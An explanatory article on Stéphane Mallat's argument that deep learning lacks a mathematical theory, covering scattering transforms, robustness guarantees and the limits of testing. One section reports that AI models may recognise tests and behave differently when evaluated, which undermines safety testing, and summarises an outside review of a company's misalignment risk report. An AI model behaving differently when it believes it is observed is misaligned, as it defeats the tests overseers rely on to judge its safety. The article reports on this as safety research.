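# Stéphane Mallat on the gap between deep learning practice and mathematical theory

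## What does Mallat mean when he says deep learning is not understood?

Deep learning is the branch of artificial intelligence that uses deep neural networks, which are functions made of many successive layers of simple operations. A computer adjusts a network's parameters using examples. These networks now recognise images, transcribe speech and translate text. Stéphane Mallat, a French applied mathematician, has said since the 2010s that nobody can yet explain mathematically why they work so well, and that an explanation will require new mathematics.

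Mallat, born in 1962, became known for his work on wavelets, short oscillating functions that measure how a signal varies at one position and one scale. He found a general way to construct them and a fast algorithm for computing with them while in the United States in the late 1980s, and this work led to the image compression standard JPEG 2000. From 2001 to 2007 he ran Let It Wave, a start-up he had founded with three former doctoral students to improve high-definition television pictures. He then went through a dry spell and, at 45, wondered whether he was too old to invent new mathematics, as he recalls in CNRS News' *Stéphane Mallat, a pioneer bridging mathematics and computer science* (2025). In 2008 he came across the results of Yann LeCun, who had developed the type of neural network most used for images, and saw in them "a genuine paradigm shift". He has worked on the mathematics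 of neural networks ever since. The Collège de France, a Paris institution whose professors give public lectures on research in progress, appointed him to a new chair of data sciences in 2017. The CNRS, the French national research organisation, gave him its Gold Medal in 2025.

### Training and generalisation

Mallat's usual example is naming the animal in a picture. He uses it in an essay for the press kit announcing his chair (Collège de France, 2017). The program receives the picture as a list of numbers and has to return the animal's name. A black-and-white picture of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels is a million numbers between 0 and 255. Each unit, or neuron, in a neural network takes some numbers v₁, v₂, … as input, multiplies them by weights w₁, w₂, …, adds up the products and subtracts a threshold b. It outputs the result if it is positive and 0 otherwise, which is max(0, Σ wₖvₖ − b). The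 outputs of one layer become the inputs of the next, and the last layer yields the name.

To train a network, people collect many images, each labelled with the correct name, and an optimisation procedure changes the weights step by step so that the network makes fewer mistakes on those images. Mallat points out that a perfect score on the training examples is of no interest in itself. A program that stored every picture with its name would also get one. The goal is generalisation, which means giving correct answers on data not used in training.

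In the same essay, Mallat writes that generalisation depends on regularities, meaning some structure in the problem that lets the algorithm connect an unknown picture with the known ones. A photograph of a dog outside the training set must share something with the dogs in it, and the network must somehow use what they share. With a million variables per picture, it is far from obvious what that is. Mallat was referring to this question when he told CNRS News that the right answers on new images are "a mystery".

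### Two senses of understanding

Mallat distinguished two senses of "understand" in January 2020, in the opening lecture of that year's course at the Collège de France. The lecture is recorded in notes by two listeners, so the wording is theirs. According to *Modèles multi-échelles et réseaux de neurones convolutifs* (Cyffers, 2020), he began by asking what it means to understand a learning system. In his account, engineers understand such systems perfectly. They have specified them completely and implemented them in a definite way, and the systems do not evolve or think by themselves. For a mathematician, several problems remain, above all where the ability to generalise comes from.

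The other set of notes, Campagne's (2020) *Notes et commentaires au sujet des conférences de S. Mallat*, words the passage slightly differently. In this version, engineers claim to have a complete understanding, but people lack the "why it works". Campagne explains that nobody can account for how well networks generalise or say when a network will be accurate on an arbitrary example. Knowing when networks work matters as much as knowing why. In *Sciences des données*, the printed summary of his first year's teaching, Mallat gives mathematics the job of finding the conditions under which learning is possible, and computer science the job of developing the algorithms.

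People can understand a method by knowing its operations or by proving how it behaves. They understand the nearest-neighbour algorithm in both senses. It stores all the training examples and, given a new picture, returns the name attached to the closest stored picture. In his 2018 course, Mallat derived a relation between its error, the number of examples, the number of variables and how gradually the right answer changes as the data change. It implies that the method fails on photographs, because the number of examples needed grows exponentially with the number of variables (the "curse of dimensionality"). For a deep network, people know the operations but have no theorem of this kind that accounts for its success.

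Reading a trained network's parameters does not help much in understanding it. Mallat's example in 2020 was AlexNet, the network with which Alex Krizhevsky won an image-classification contest in 2012. According to Cyffers, Mallat taught that one can hardly tell from AlexNet's architecture what sort of knowledge it has acquired, and that the weights do not reveal this either, because they depend on the values from which training started. If two training runs can produce networks that do the same job with different weights, a list of the weights cannot explain why the networks work.

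A case from chemistry makes the gap plainer still, I think because so little else is missing from it.

Chemists train neural networks to estimate the energy of a molecule from examples. Physicists already know that the Schrödinger equation of quantum mechanics determines this energy, but the networks make good estimates without using it. According to Campagne's report of the lecture, nobody understands how the networks' computations relate to the equation. Researchers can see every operation a network performs, but they can't explain why those operations should give results that agree with the equation.

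"Perfectly" slightly overstates the engineers' understanding. Both listeners report Mallat as adding that nearly all the work goes into choosing the architecture, the fixed design of layers and connections. Campagne puts it at 99% of design time, which is surely not meant literally. Still, someone who knew why networks succeed could presumably work out a good design from the problem, or at least rule out most bad ones. Engineers can say exactly what they have built, but much less often why it works better than the alternatives.

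Mallat's claim is about mathematical understanding. It is compatible with networks working very well and with mathematicians knowing something about them. He told CNRS News that networks begin by computing something like a wavelet transform, but that the properties of the deeper layers remain poorly understood.

### "Very much an empirical field"

In May 2020, a few months after the lecture, Mallat called machine learning "very much an empirical field" in the Simons Foundation article *Deconstructing Machine Learning's Black Box*. The article is about the Flatiron Institute, the foundation's research centre in New York, where he was also a research scientist. He explained that many algorithms work well, but researchers do not know what kinds of structure they learn or what mathematics underlies them.

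Mallat means "empirical" fairly literally. In a 2024 interview with Foffano in *Physics and Machine Learning*, he described a machine learning experiment as developing an algorithm that learns to do a task accurately by training on a very large data set. Researchers keep the design if its accuracy is good.

The data challenges that go with his course work the same way on a small scale. Companies, hospitals and laboratories supply real problems, such as recognising celebrities in videos or predicting the output of wind turbines. Participants train a program on examples with known answers, then submit predictions for test data whose answers the organisers keep hidden, and a website computes the error. In 2020 participants could submit at most twice a day. Cyffers notes that over two months even this was enough for a determined participant to work out the hidden answers from the scores, so the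 organisers based the final result on further data that they had kept hidden until then. Mallat also warned his students that neural networks often did not do very well on real, noisy data, and that they would find this out by trying.

With precautions like these, researchers can measure generalisation quite reliably. They can show that a network gives right answers on data resembling the test data, but not why it does. Without knowing why, they have little basis for predicting how robust the network will be when the data change.

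### Engineering before science

This may not be unusual, since engineers have built working devices before anyone had the science to explain them. Two prominent researchers have compared deep learning with such cases, but Mallat does not seem to have done so. In his summary of his inaugural lecture of 11 January 2018, he writes only that deep networks had obtained spectacular results that mathematics was far from able to explain. The comparison is also absent from the 2024 interview, the 2025 profile, and the publisher's description of his 2026 book, *Mathématiques de l'Intelligence pas si Artificielle* (CNRS Editions), which focuses on the continuity of ideas behind AI.

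He comes closest in an aside in the 2020 lecture. Campagne reports him saying that mathematicians who want to start from a clean slate often arrive, after many detours, at what engineers had already devised. Mallat's own career offers a milder example, in which ideas passed back and forth between practice and theory within a few years. An intuition from image processing led him to solve a problem about wavelets posed by the mathematician Yves Meyer, and he then used the abstract theory to find a fast way to compute the wavelet transform.

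LeCun made the comparison in a lecture at Harvard in September 2019. Physicists in particular worry about using networks they cannot interpret, since they learn no new physics from a pattern that nobody understands. According to Harvard Magazine's *Neural-Network Pioneer Yann LeCun on AI and Physics*, LeCun played the problem down, arguing that technology usually comes before science and that Galileo used the telescope long before scientists understood optics.

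Tomaso Poggio, who works on the theory of learning at MIT, prefers an analogy with electricity. In *BI 229 Tomaso Poggio* (2026), an episode of the podcast Brain Inspired, he starts with Alessandro Volta's invention of the battery in 1800, which gave people their first continuous source of current. Electrochemistry followed within fifteen or twenty years, then electric motors and generators. James Clerk Maxwell published his theory of electromagnetism in 1864. By Poggio's account, people did not really know what electricity was for some sixty years, but they still built useful machines with it. He places artificial intelligence somewhere between Volta and Maxwell, but does not know where. In light of this history, he partly regrets waiting to apply machine learning to practical problems until he had a theory of it, in 1990.

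The comparison does support the idea that a theory can arrive late and still matter. By 1864 nobody needed Maxwell's equations to believe in electric motors, but the equations were still valuable, and the podcast's host credits them with much of what came later, including computers. The success of neural networks is therefore a poor argument against looking for an explanation. Poggio also mentions Ohm, Ampère and Faraday, who found laws of limited scope during those sixty years, well before there was a general theory. If deep learning follows the same course, we would expect similar partial results first.

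The examples of Galileo and Volta do not show that deep learning must get a theory. They were chosen from optics and electromagnetism, which did get theories, and if we choose only such cases, the theory will always arrive. Poggio calls the story a metaphor, not to be taken too literally, and says he hopes for a theory. He expects something more like the principles of molecular biology, such as the double helix, and is almost sure it will not be four equations. He also allows that machines might develop the theory instead of people, and that people might be unable to follow it.

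Mallat has a better reason than historical precedent for thinking there is something to find. If a network correctly estimates the energy of molecules from a limited number of examples, the problem must be less complex than it looked. Campagne reports that Mallat concluded from this in 2020 that learning systems are instruments for exploring complexity. No method could learn an arbitrary function of that many variables, so the network's success is evidence of some regularity in the problem. It does not show whether people can state that regularity in a usable form.

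The electrical comparison is also weak because Maxwell's equations hold whatever people use the current for, whereas a network's success at naming animals depends partly on the network and partly on what pictures of animals are like. The theory Mallat needs therefore has to cover the data as well as the network. In his essay for the Collège de France, Mallat says that one ambition of applied mathematics is to reveal correspondences between fields as far apart as image recognition, quantum chemistry and cosmology. If those correspondences hold, one body of mathematics might serve all these fields; otherwise, each kind of data may need its own explanation.

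## What does he say the theory lacks?

Mallat wants a theory that identifies the regularity in images, sounds or molecules and proves that deep networks can use it. His argument starts from a calculation that makes learning from examples look impossible.

### The curse of dimensionality

Suppose a program has to guess the value of a function at a new point from its values at known points. With one variable between 0 and 1, ten points spaced 0.1 apart leave every new point close to a known one. With two variables the same spacing takes 100 points, with three it takes 1,000, and with d variables it takes about 10^d. Mallat used this example in his 2019 lectures, and the number of points becomes a problem at around 20 variables, according to *Notes and Comments on S. Mallat’s Lectures at Collège de France (2019)* (Campagne, 2019). A picture of a million pixels would need 10^1,000,000 examples.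 ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, has 1.2 million for training, about enough for such a grid in six variables.

The spacing of the examples limits the error. Suppose f varies at a bounded rate, so that |f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ C‖x − x′‖ for some constant C. If the program copies the answer from a neighbour at distance ε, it is wrong by at most Cε. Keeping the error near ε therefore takes about ε^−d examples, and halving the error takes 2^d times as many. That multiplier is 1,024 for d = 10, and it has about 301,000 digits for an image with a million pixels.

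Assuming that a function is smooth in the usual sense hardly helps when it has many variables. In his 2018–2019 course, Mallat showed that if a function of d variables has m derivatives, a network with one hidden layer between input and output reaches error ε with about ε^(−d/m) neurons. With two derivatives and a million variables, halving the error still multiplies the number of neurons by 2^500,000.

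Networks learn from a million or so photographs, so the functions they learn must have some strong regularity. Mallat (2016), in *Understanding Deep Convolutional Networks*, considers specifying this regularity one of the core mathematical problems. The curse of dimensionality doesn't show what the regularity is, because it concerns the worst function that varies at a bounded rate, and a function can be better than the worst in many ways. Similar architectures work for images, speech, language and physics, which Mallat takes as a sign that these problems share some regularity.

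### Approximation, optimisation and generalisation

Even with the regularity in hand, a theory of deep networks would have three separate things to explain.

One question, called approximation, is whether any setting of the weights makes the network compute f closely enough. A network with one hidden layer can approximate any continuous function as closely as you like, given enough neurons. Mallat proved this well-known theorem in his course for neurons that output max(t, 0). He first approximated the function with sines and cosines, then approximated each of those with straight line segments.

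The theorem does not give the number of neurons, which could be astronomical. *The Mathematics of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 survey by the mathematician Gabriel Peyré, describes a better result by Andrew Barron, who found a class of functions for which the error falls like 1/√n with n neurons. Halving the error then takes only four times as many neurons, whatever the number of variables. The functions must have a Fourier transform (their breakdown into waves) with little weight at high frequencies, and Mallat notes that this sort of condition rarely holds in applications. He adds that no general theorem explains why more layers help with the functions that arise in practice.

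Optimisation is the problem of finding good weights. Each training step moves the weights in the direction that most reduces the error on the examples. If the error, as a function of the weights, is shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point, Mallat can prove that the distance to the best weights shrinks exponentially with the number of steps. A deep network's error instead has many hollows where training could get stuck, yet training usually finds good weights. Hollows much worse than the best one must therefore be rare, and Mallat says their rarity depends on the network's architecture in ways researchers still understand poorly.

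The remaining gap is generalisation, which Mallat treats under the statistical heading of "estimation". Fitting more parameters normally requires more examples. Campagne gives typical figures of 10^5 to 10^6 examples for 10^8 parameters, which should be far too few. Something in the architecture or the training must favour weights that also work on new data, although nobody explicitly imposed this preference. In the following year's course, Mallat taught that surplus parameters even seem to help, citing "double descent" curves, in which the error on new data falls, rises and then falls again as the network grows.

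The theorems here concern networks with one hidden layer, bowl-shaped error functions, or functions with unusual Fourier transforms. Mallat had such restrictions in mind when he wrote, in his summary of the 2018–2019 course, that the known theorems cover only simplified cases, often far from the conditions in which people use networks. He concluded that the mathematical understanding of deep networks was still essentially an open problem.

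### Three kinds of regularity

Mallat does have candidates for the missing regularity. He proposes three: separation of scales, symmetry and sparsity.

Separation of scales comes from physics. To calculate the forces on one particle among a million, a physicist can treat nearby particles individually and combine distant ones into larger and larger groups. If the groups double in size with distance, about 20 of them replace the million particles. In general, d variables become roughly log d. But covering even 20 variables at a spacing of 0.1 takes 10^20 points, so separating scales does not overcome the curse of dimensionality by itself. The groups also affect one another. In his 2016 paper, Mallat called it a major challenge to capture interactions between small and large structures with few variables.

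A symmetry is a change to the data that does not change the answer. A handwritten 3 is still a 3 if it moves to the left. The convolutional networks LeCun developed have this symmetry built in, because they apply the same weights at every position. But two numbers are enough to describe a shift, so this symmetry removes very little of the complexity. Mallat is more interested in small deformations, such as the differences between two people's handwriting, which can vary from point to point and so constrain the function much more. They preserve the answer only up to a limit, because enough bending turns a 1 into a 7.

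Sparsity means that a few elements from a large set, called a dictionary, are enough to describe the data. In most pictures, for example, nearly all wavelet measurements are close to zero, with a few large ones at edges and other sharp changes. A dictionary might also consist of typical patterns, a handful of which determine what a picture shows.

Mallat sees signs of all three properties in working networks: successive layers deal with larger parts of a picture, their outputs change less under symmetries, and many neurons output zero. These observations do not prove that the three properties make learning possible. In 2019 he still listed as open questions whether networks learn dictionaries and how their learned weights relate to symmetries.

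### The scattering transform

Mallat designed a network simple enough to prove things about, called the scattering transform. It has the layered form of a convolutional network, but its filters are wavelets fixed in advance. It is meant to describe a picture by numbers that stay the same when the picture shifts and change only a little when it deforms.

The Fourier transform doesn't quite do this. Shifting a picture doesn't change the strengths of its frequencies, but stretching it by 1% moves a frequency of 10 by 0.1 and a frequency of 1,000 by 10. Fine details can therefore end up with a completely different description. Wavelets avoid this problem by grouping frequencies into bands that get wider as the frequency rises, so a frequency that moves by 1% mostly stays in the same band.

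To compute the transform in *Invariant Scattering Convolution Networks*, Bruna and Mallat (2012) filter the picture x with a wavelet ψ₁ of some size and orientation, which measures how well the picture matches the wavelet at each position. The results oscillate around zero, so averaging them directly would give roughly zero. They therefore take the modulus |x ⋆ ψ₁|, where ⋆ stands for filtering, which keeps the strength of each match and discards its phase. They then average this over a window φ about 2^J pixels wide, which gives a number that barely changes when the picture shifts by much less than 2^J pixels.

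The averaging also loses information about how the matches were arranged inside the window. To recover some of it, they filter |x ⋆ ψ₁| with a second wavelet, take the modulus again, and average. After m rounds the result is

S(x) = | … ||x ⋆ ψ₁| ⋆ ψ₂| … ⋆ ψₘ| ⋆ φ

and the full description collects these numbers for many choices of wavelets. On ordinary photographs, zero to three rounds captured about 99% of the signal's energy, and Bruna and Mallat used at most two in their experiments.

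Mallat had proved the main properties in *Group Invariant Scattering* (2011). Suppose a deformation moves each point u of the picture by τ(u), giving a new picture x′. Then

‖S(x′) − S(x)‖ ≤ C m ‖x‖ (2^−J max|τ| + max|∇τ|)

for some constant C, apart from a term that is negligible when the deformation is smooth. The first term in the brackets depends on how far points move, and it shrinks as the window widens. The second depends on how much the picture stretches or bends. For a pure shift the second term is zero, so with a wide enough window the description hardly changes at all. With a wide window, a deformation that stretches the picture by at most 1% changes the description by at most a constant times 1%.

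The theorem holds for every picture and every small deformation, without any training. But it is only about the description, and a classifier still has to learn from examples which descriptions go with which names. Photographs of two different dogs are not small deformations of each other, so the theorem does not apply to them.

Scattering suits handwritten digits much better, since they differ mainly by shifts and deformations. Bruna and Mallat tested it on MNIST, which has 60,000 training digits and 10,000 test digits. With a standard classifier on top, scattering got 0.43% of the test digits wrong, against 0.53% for a convolutional network with learned filters, a difference of ten digits. A more informative comparison used only 300 training examples, and the error was 4.7% for scattering and 7.18% for the learned network. We would expect this if the fixed filters supply prior information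 that the other network has to learn. With 10,000 examples, the learned network was very slightly ahead.

Scattering also did well on textures. On a collection of 61 materials photographed from different angles and in different light, its error rate was 0.2%, compared with 1% for a classifier based on Fourier frequencies and 1.53% for an earlier method using a learned dictionary of texture elements. The theory explains part of this result. Two textures can contain the same frequencies in the same strengths and still look different, and the second round of filtering can distinguish them. When Bruna and Mallat used only one round, the error rate rose to 0.5%.

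### Where scattering falls short

Photographs of objects were harder. Oyallon and Mallat (2014), in *Deep Roto-Translation Scattering for Object Classification*, added wavelets that also act on rotations, and compared the result with the best networks trained on labelled images. These are the percentages of pictures each method named correctly:

| Image collection | Scattering | Learned network |
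|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 82.3 | 91.8 |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 56.8 | 65.4 |
| Caltech-101 (101 classes) | 79.9 | 91.4 |
| Caltech-256 (256 classes) | 43.6 | 70.6 |

The Caltech comparisons are somewhat unfair to scattering, because the learned networks had first trained on the much larger ImageNet. The CIFAR gaps are harder to explain away. Oyallon and Mallat suggested that learned networks capture important geometric properties that scattering misses, and called understanding these properties "an open challenge". They could have built in more groups of transformations without much difficulty, but they did not know which ones mattered.

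Mallat's group then tried to find out how much learning they had to add. In *Scaling the Scattering Transform* (2017), Oyallon, Belilovsky and Zagoruyko put a few learned layers on top of scattering and matched AlexNet on ImageNet, but nobody could say what the added layers were doing.

In *Deep Network Classification by Scattering and Homotopy Dictionary Learning* (2019), Zarka, Thiry and colleagues, including Mallat, replaced those layers with an operation that has a definite mathematical meaning. Their network learns a dictionary D of 2,048 vectors and approximates the scattering output β with a small number of them. It does this by finding non-negative coefficients α that minimise ½‖Dα − β‖² + λ‖α‖₁, where a larger λ favours using fewer vectors. After training, only about 4% of the coefficients were non-zero.

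They counted an answer as correct if the right name was among the program's five best guesses. By this measure, scattering alone scored 65.3%, scattering with the dictionary 81.0%, and AlexNet 79.1%. They think the dictionary removes clutter, meaning variation unrelated to what the picture shows. This is good evidence that sparsity matters, but it doesn't fully explain even this network, because the final classifier was still an ordinary learned network with two hidden layers. Replacing that classifier with a simple linear one lowered the score to 73.7%.

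ResNet-152, a much deeper learned network, scored 94.1%, which was 13 points higher. Zarka and colleagues raised their network's score to 83.7% by letting training choose a second matrix freely, but the network then no longer computed the sparse description, and they wrote that it was "not mathematically understood". Their theorem did not cover the version that did compute the sparse description either. They had proved that the layers converge quickly to the right description if a measure of how much the dictionary vectors overlap is below ½, but in the trained network it was about 60. They checked numerically that the layers converged anyway, which their theorem does not explain.

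In 2016 Mallat sketched how scattering theory might extend to learned networks, whose deeper layers could handle increasingly large groups of symmetries. He noted that general deep networks need not have this structure, and he did not address how training finds the weights. He described the framework as only a first step. Scattering explains how a network can cope with shifts, small deformations and many textures, but not what else it learns from a million photographs.

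### The theory in 2025 and 2026

Peyré's January 2025 survey shows progress on some of the same questions. Mathematicians still understand networks with one hidden layer best. Lénaïc Chizat and Francis Bach have shown that training such a network does not get stuck in a poor local minimum if it has enough neurons. For very deep networks there are partial results, including a proof that training succeeds if it starts close enough to weights that already fit the data. Peyré describes the general problem of training deep networks as "still largely unresolved", and he lists the training of transformers, the architecture behind large language models, as open. He calls generalisation crucial but deliberately leaves it out of the survey.

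Simon, Kunin and twelve colleagues are more optimistic. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), they argue that a theory is already taking shape, and propose to call it "learning mechanics". Their evidence includes results on simplified networks whose training mathematicians can solve exactly, and on the limit of infinitely wide networks. They also cite simple laws relating a network's performance to its size and the amount of data, and rules for transferring training settings from small networks to large ones. They also note that different networks often end up with similar internal representations, which suggests that there is something general to explain.

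Some of this already has practical uses, such as deciding how to divide computing power between a larger network and more data. But the same authors write that understanding "remains primitive" and that theory plays little part in everyday practice. They therefore disagree with Mallat less than the title suggests, at least about the present.

Simon and colleagues want a different kind of theory from Mallat's. His scattering theorem gives a guarantee for every picture, including the worst case, while they prefer accurate predictions of average behavior, tested by experiment. They expect the subject to develop more like physics than like mathematics. Their approach may well be quicker, since worst-case guarantees for deep networks have mostly been too weak to explain how well the networks perform. They also put more weight on the training process than Mallat does. He starts from the regularity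 of the data, and Simon and colleagues concede that real data have so far "defied simple characterization".

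## Why does he think the gap matters for reliability and trust?

People already use neural networks in places where a mistake could kill someone, and Mallat's worry is that nobody can say in advance when the mistakes will come. He makes the argument in pieces, in several texts and talks. Put together, it runs roughly like this:

1. A network in use meets cases that nobody trained or tested it on.
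2. Tests cover only a sample of those cases.
3. Engineers could extend the test results to the remaining cases if they knew what structure the network had learned. They don't know, so they can't say when it will fail.
4. Where a failure could do serious harm, somebody has to supply this knowledge, and that takes mathematics.

Mallat leaves the point about tests mostly implicit, but he states the others fairly directly. He writes in his signed essay for the Collège de France press kit of December 2017 that mathematics is important for guaranteeing robust results, especially in critical uses such as medicine and self-driving cars. A result is robust if it stays right when the input changes slightly or when conditions differ from those in training. He gives the same two examples in *L'apprentissage face à la malédiction de la grande dimension*, a video introducing his first course.

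In May 2020, Mallat told the Simons Foundation that "we cannot interpret results or guarantee their robustness" because researchers do not understand the structures that algorithms learn.

The press kit also contains two unsigned pages in which the Collège de France asks for more than Mallat does. It calls for scientific assurance that aberrant behaviour does not exist in medical and driving applications, and for certainty that an algorithm will not be wrong on a case it has never analysed. I doubt any theory could provide that. Some photographs are too blurred for anyone to name the animal, and theorems about generalisation usually show that errors are rare, not that they never happen. In his signed pages, Mallat asks only for guarantees of robustness, which is more reasonable.

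### Robustness, efficiency and control

In his January 2020 lecture, Mallat sorted the mathematical problems into robustness, efficiency and control. According to Cyffers, robustness meant giving consistent answers on similar inputs, and he taught that learning systems often lack it. In an example from her notes, adding a filter that people can't see to a picture makes the network mislabel it. Mallat said researchers had found instabilities like this in all networks. By then, networks made fewer mistakes than people on the ImageNet photographs, partly because people don't know some of ImageNet's categories well, but people were still far more robust.

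An invisible change can matter so much partly because an image has so many pixels. Suppose the score for "dog" is a weighted sum of a million pixel values, with weights that all have about the same size w. If every pixel goes up or down by one grey level at random, most of the changes cancel and the score moves by about 1,000w. If someone instead chooses each change to match the sign of the pixel's weight, the changes add up and the score moves by about 1,000,000w, a thousand times as far, even though the change to the image is just as faint. A deep network behaves much like a weighted sum when the change is small enough.

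The same calculation suggests that ordinary testing misses these failures because random noise would almost never produce the right combination of changes. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a tutorial on networks with provable robustness, uses the word "attack" for such changes because the worst case is so much worse than the typical one, though the mathematics does not require anyone to intend harm.

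Efficiency concerns the amount of data and computing time that learning takes. Mallat taught that some training runs cost so much that one can wonder whether the methods suit the tasks at all. Later in the lecture, he contrasted this with newborn babies, who learn to recognise hands in about ten days even though hands change shape constantly. One possible explanation is that babies pick up the correlation between a hand grasping an object and the object starting to move. Efficiency has less to do with trust than robustness does, but the two are connected in medicine, where a rare disease may provide only a few examples.

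Mallat used "control" to mean choosing an architecture for a given problem and knowing what each part of it does, not preventing AI systems from escaping human control. Engineers had very few answers to guide them, so they worked largely by trial and error. They could use a second learning system, such as one that imitates natural selection, to find a good design, but that wouldn't show why the design works.

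Mallat gave his students a more informative procedure, which was to start by describing the data using what they already knew about the problem, then get the best results they could by applying a simple linear classifier to that description. When they got stuck, they could move to a more complex system and look for what it had learned that their assumptions had left out. He seems to have had a similar aim for his research. In a statement published by PRAIRIE, a Paris institute for AI research, he calls simplifying architectures without losing performance an important direction.

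### Is testing enough?

People trust many things that they have tested but do not fully understand. Doctors prescribed lithium for bipolar disorder for decades without knowing how it worked, because trials showed that it did. Mallat's lecture included a similar case. Hearing aids need to pick out one voice from background noise, and in 2018 the researchers Luo and Mesgarani built a network that could separate voices, which had seemed impossible. Cyffers reports that nobody knew how it worked, though its first layer resembled a standard breakdown of sound into frequencies. The lack of a mathematical proof would be a strange reason to withhold a better hearing aid.

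Testing also has some mathematics behind it, which does not depend on what is inside the network. Suppose a network fails on a fraction p of the cases it will meet in use, and testers draw n of those cases at random. The chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ, which drops below 5% once n is about 3/p. So if a network gets all 10,000 randomly drawn cases right, we can be 95% confident that it fails on fewer than about 3 in 10,000.

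That is good enough for many purposes, but probably not for cars. In the United States, a little over one person dies for every 100 million miles of driving. To show with the same confidence that a self-driving car causes no more than one death per 100 million miles, its makers would need to drive it about 300 million miles without a death. If they then changed the network substantially, they would in principle have to start again.

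The calculation also assumes that the test cases resemble those that arise in use. A car tested in California may later be driven in snow, and a hospital may buy a different scanner. Mallat's argument is strongest here, because the statistics cover only the conditions the testers sampled. To extend the results to other conditions, the testers need to know something about the network or the data.

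The comparison with aircraft supports Mallat's view. Manufacturers test aircraft extensively, but they also use aerodynamics and the mechanics of materials to identify dangerous loads and speeds, and to predict from a test at one speed how an aircraft will behave at another. Developers of neural networks have much less theory to guide their choice of tests.

Medicines are a better counterexample, since drug trials often do without a theory of this kind. But regulators handle the uncertainty by restricting who may take a new drug and watching for side effects after approval. They could treat a network that reads scans the same way, approving it only for certain scanners and patients, with a doctor checking the results. I think this is the most serious objection to Mallat's conclusion. Critical uses need some way to limit the harm from unexpected failures, but it doesn't have to be a mathematical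 theory.

### What a proof covers

A theorem is also limited, because it applies only where its assumptions hold. Mallat's scattering transform, for instance, is proved to be stable under small deformations of a picture, but the proof doesn't cover the differences between two dogs. Someone still has to check that the assumptions hold in practice, usually by collecting data and testing.

Researchers can now prove that some trained networks are robust, though only against small changes. They usually use the Lipschitz constant L, which limits how fast a network's scores can vary, as C did for the function in the curse of dimensionality. Suppose the network gives picture x a score for each possible name, and the top name leads the next by a margin m. If the picture changes to x′, the lead can shrink by at most √2 L‖x′ − x‖, so the name cannot change while ‖x′ − x‖ is below m/(√2 L). The operator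 can compute this threshold for each new picture while the network is in use.

For an ordinary deep network, the provable constant is often too large to be useful because the bounds for the layers multiply. If each of twenty layers could double a change, the combined factor would be about a million. Researchers therefore build networks from layers that cannot amplify changes, but this restriction makes high accuracy harder to reach.

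*LipNeXt* (2026) extends this approach to networks with a billion parameters. Among the earlier results it lists is a 2025 network called BRONet, tested on Tiny-ImageNet, a collection of small photographs of 200 kinds of object. BRONet named 41.2% of the pictures correctly. The percentage that it named correctly with a proof that no change up to a given size could alter the answer was lower:

| Size of change | Correct, with proof (%) |
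|---|---|
| 36/255 | 29.0 |
| 72/255 | 19.0 |
| 108/255 | 12.1 |

The *LipNeXt* networks did better than BRONet on all of these measures. They improved on earlier work almost everywhere, except at the largest of these changes on CIFAR-10, where an older network did better but was less accurate overall.

These sizes are very small. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values, on a scale from 0 to 1. A Tiny-ImageNet picture has 64 by 64 pixels with three colour values each, or 12,288 values. Raising each value by one level out of 255 is a change of size √12,288/255, or about 111/255. So even the largest size in the table does not cover making the whole picture imperceptibly brighter, let alone fog or a new camera angle. The proof also shows only that the network will give the altered pictures the same name as the original, so if that name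 was wrong, it will be wrong for them too.

Still, these results count against Mallat's 2020 argument that nobody could guarantee robustness because nobody understood what networks had learned. The designers of these networks can guarantee one kind of robustness without knowing what structure the networks have found. But they cannot guarantee correct answers on new photographs, and to do that they would probably need the kind of knowledge Mallat is seeking.

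### Trust without a proof

No comparable guarantee covers the general behaviour of a large language model, so judgements about its safety have to rest on other evidence. For example, Anthropic's recent *Risk Report* (2026) assesses, among other things, the danger from misalignment in its Claude models, where a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. The company bases its argument on tests, how it trained the models, experience with earlier models and monitoring of models in use. It lists as a limitation that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes. If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, the tests are not a random sample of its behaviour, and the calculation with 3/p no longer applies.

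METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed this part of the report in October 2026. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk of catastrophic harm was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because the safeguards or training were good. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. The review was fairly lightweight and used only Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication or redacted parts of it, but made no redactions.

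This is METR's view, not Mallat's, and it concerns a different danger from a misread scan, but it bears on his point about tests. A company has far more evidence than most users of neural networks ever collect, and outside reviewers still think it can't rule out the failure that matters most. Their reason for thinking the risk is low will also weaken as models become more capable.

It is less clear that Mallat's kind of theory would settle whether a model will act against its developers' intentions. To prove that it won't, someone would first have to state those intentions precisely enough for a theorem, which is much harder than stating that a picture of a dog should keep its label. A theory of how networks generalise might help predict how a model behaves outside its tests, but nobody has shown this yet.

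### Regulation and schools

CNRS News asked Mallat in September 2025 whether artificial intelligence threatens society. He answered that it brings remarkable advances, for example in medicine, but carries risks "like any technology", and he named privacy and military use. He thinks controlling and regulating AI systems is crucial, but not a job for governments alone. He said everyone will have to adapt, which requires "understanding AI, and not mythologizing it". He did not say what the rules should be, or whether they should require mathematical guarantees.

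Mallat does not appear to have commented publicly on humans losing control of AI or on catastrophic risk. He mentioned neither in the CNRS interview, although it gave him an obvious chance to raise them. CNRS Editions' description of his 2026 book also omits both, but a publisher's summary is weak evidence about a whole book. His silence does not imply that he thinks these risks are small.

Mallat contributes to public understanding through MathAData, a programme that teaches school mathematics through AI problems. He created it in response to a crisis in high school mathematics that particularly affects girls and disadvantaged students, according to Fondation de l'ENS's *MathAData*. It aims to revive interest in the subject, build intuition through computer experiments, and introduce the basics of AI. Teachers get practical sessions for specific curriculum chapters, partly on the computer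 and partly on paper, each with a real AI challenge. Mallat's team is developing and testing material with mathematics teachers around Lille, according to Académie de Lille's *LABORAMATH* (2026). The programme also ran an AI challenge for high school students. Collège de France's *MathAData* (2025) used the slogan "Code a neural network. With high school maths!" to announce a conference on the results that June.

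## How has his view changed since the 2010s?

In 2016, Mallat thought mathematicians understood little about deep networks, and in October 2025 he was still writing much the same. But his search for an explanation has moved from the symmetries that help a network identify what is in a picture to how probable each possible picture is.

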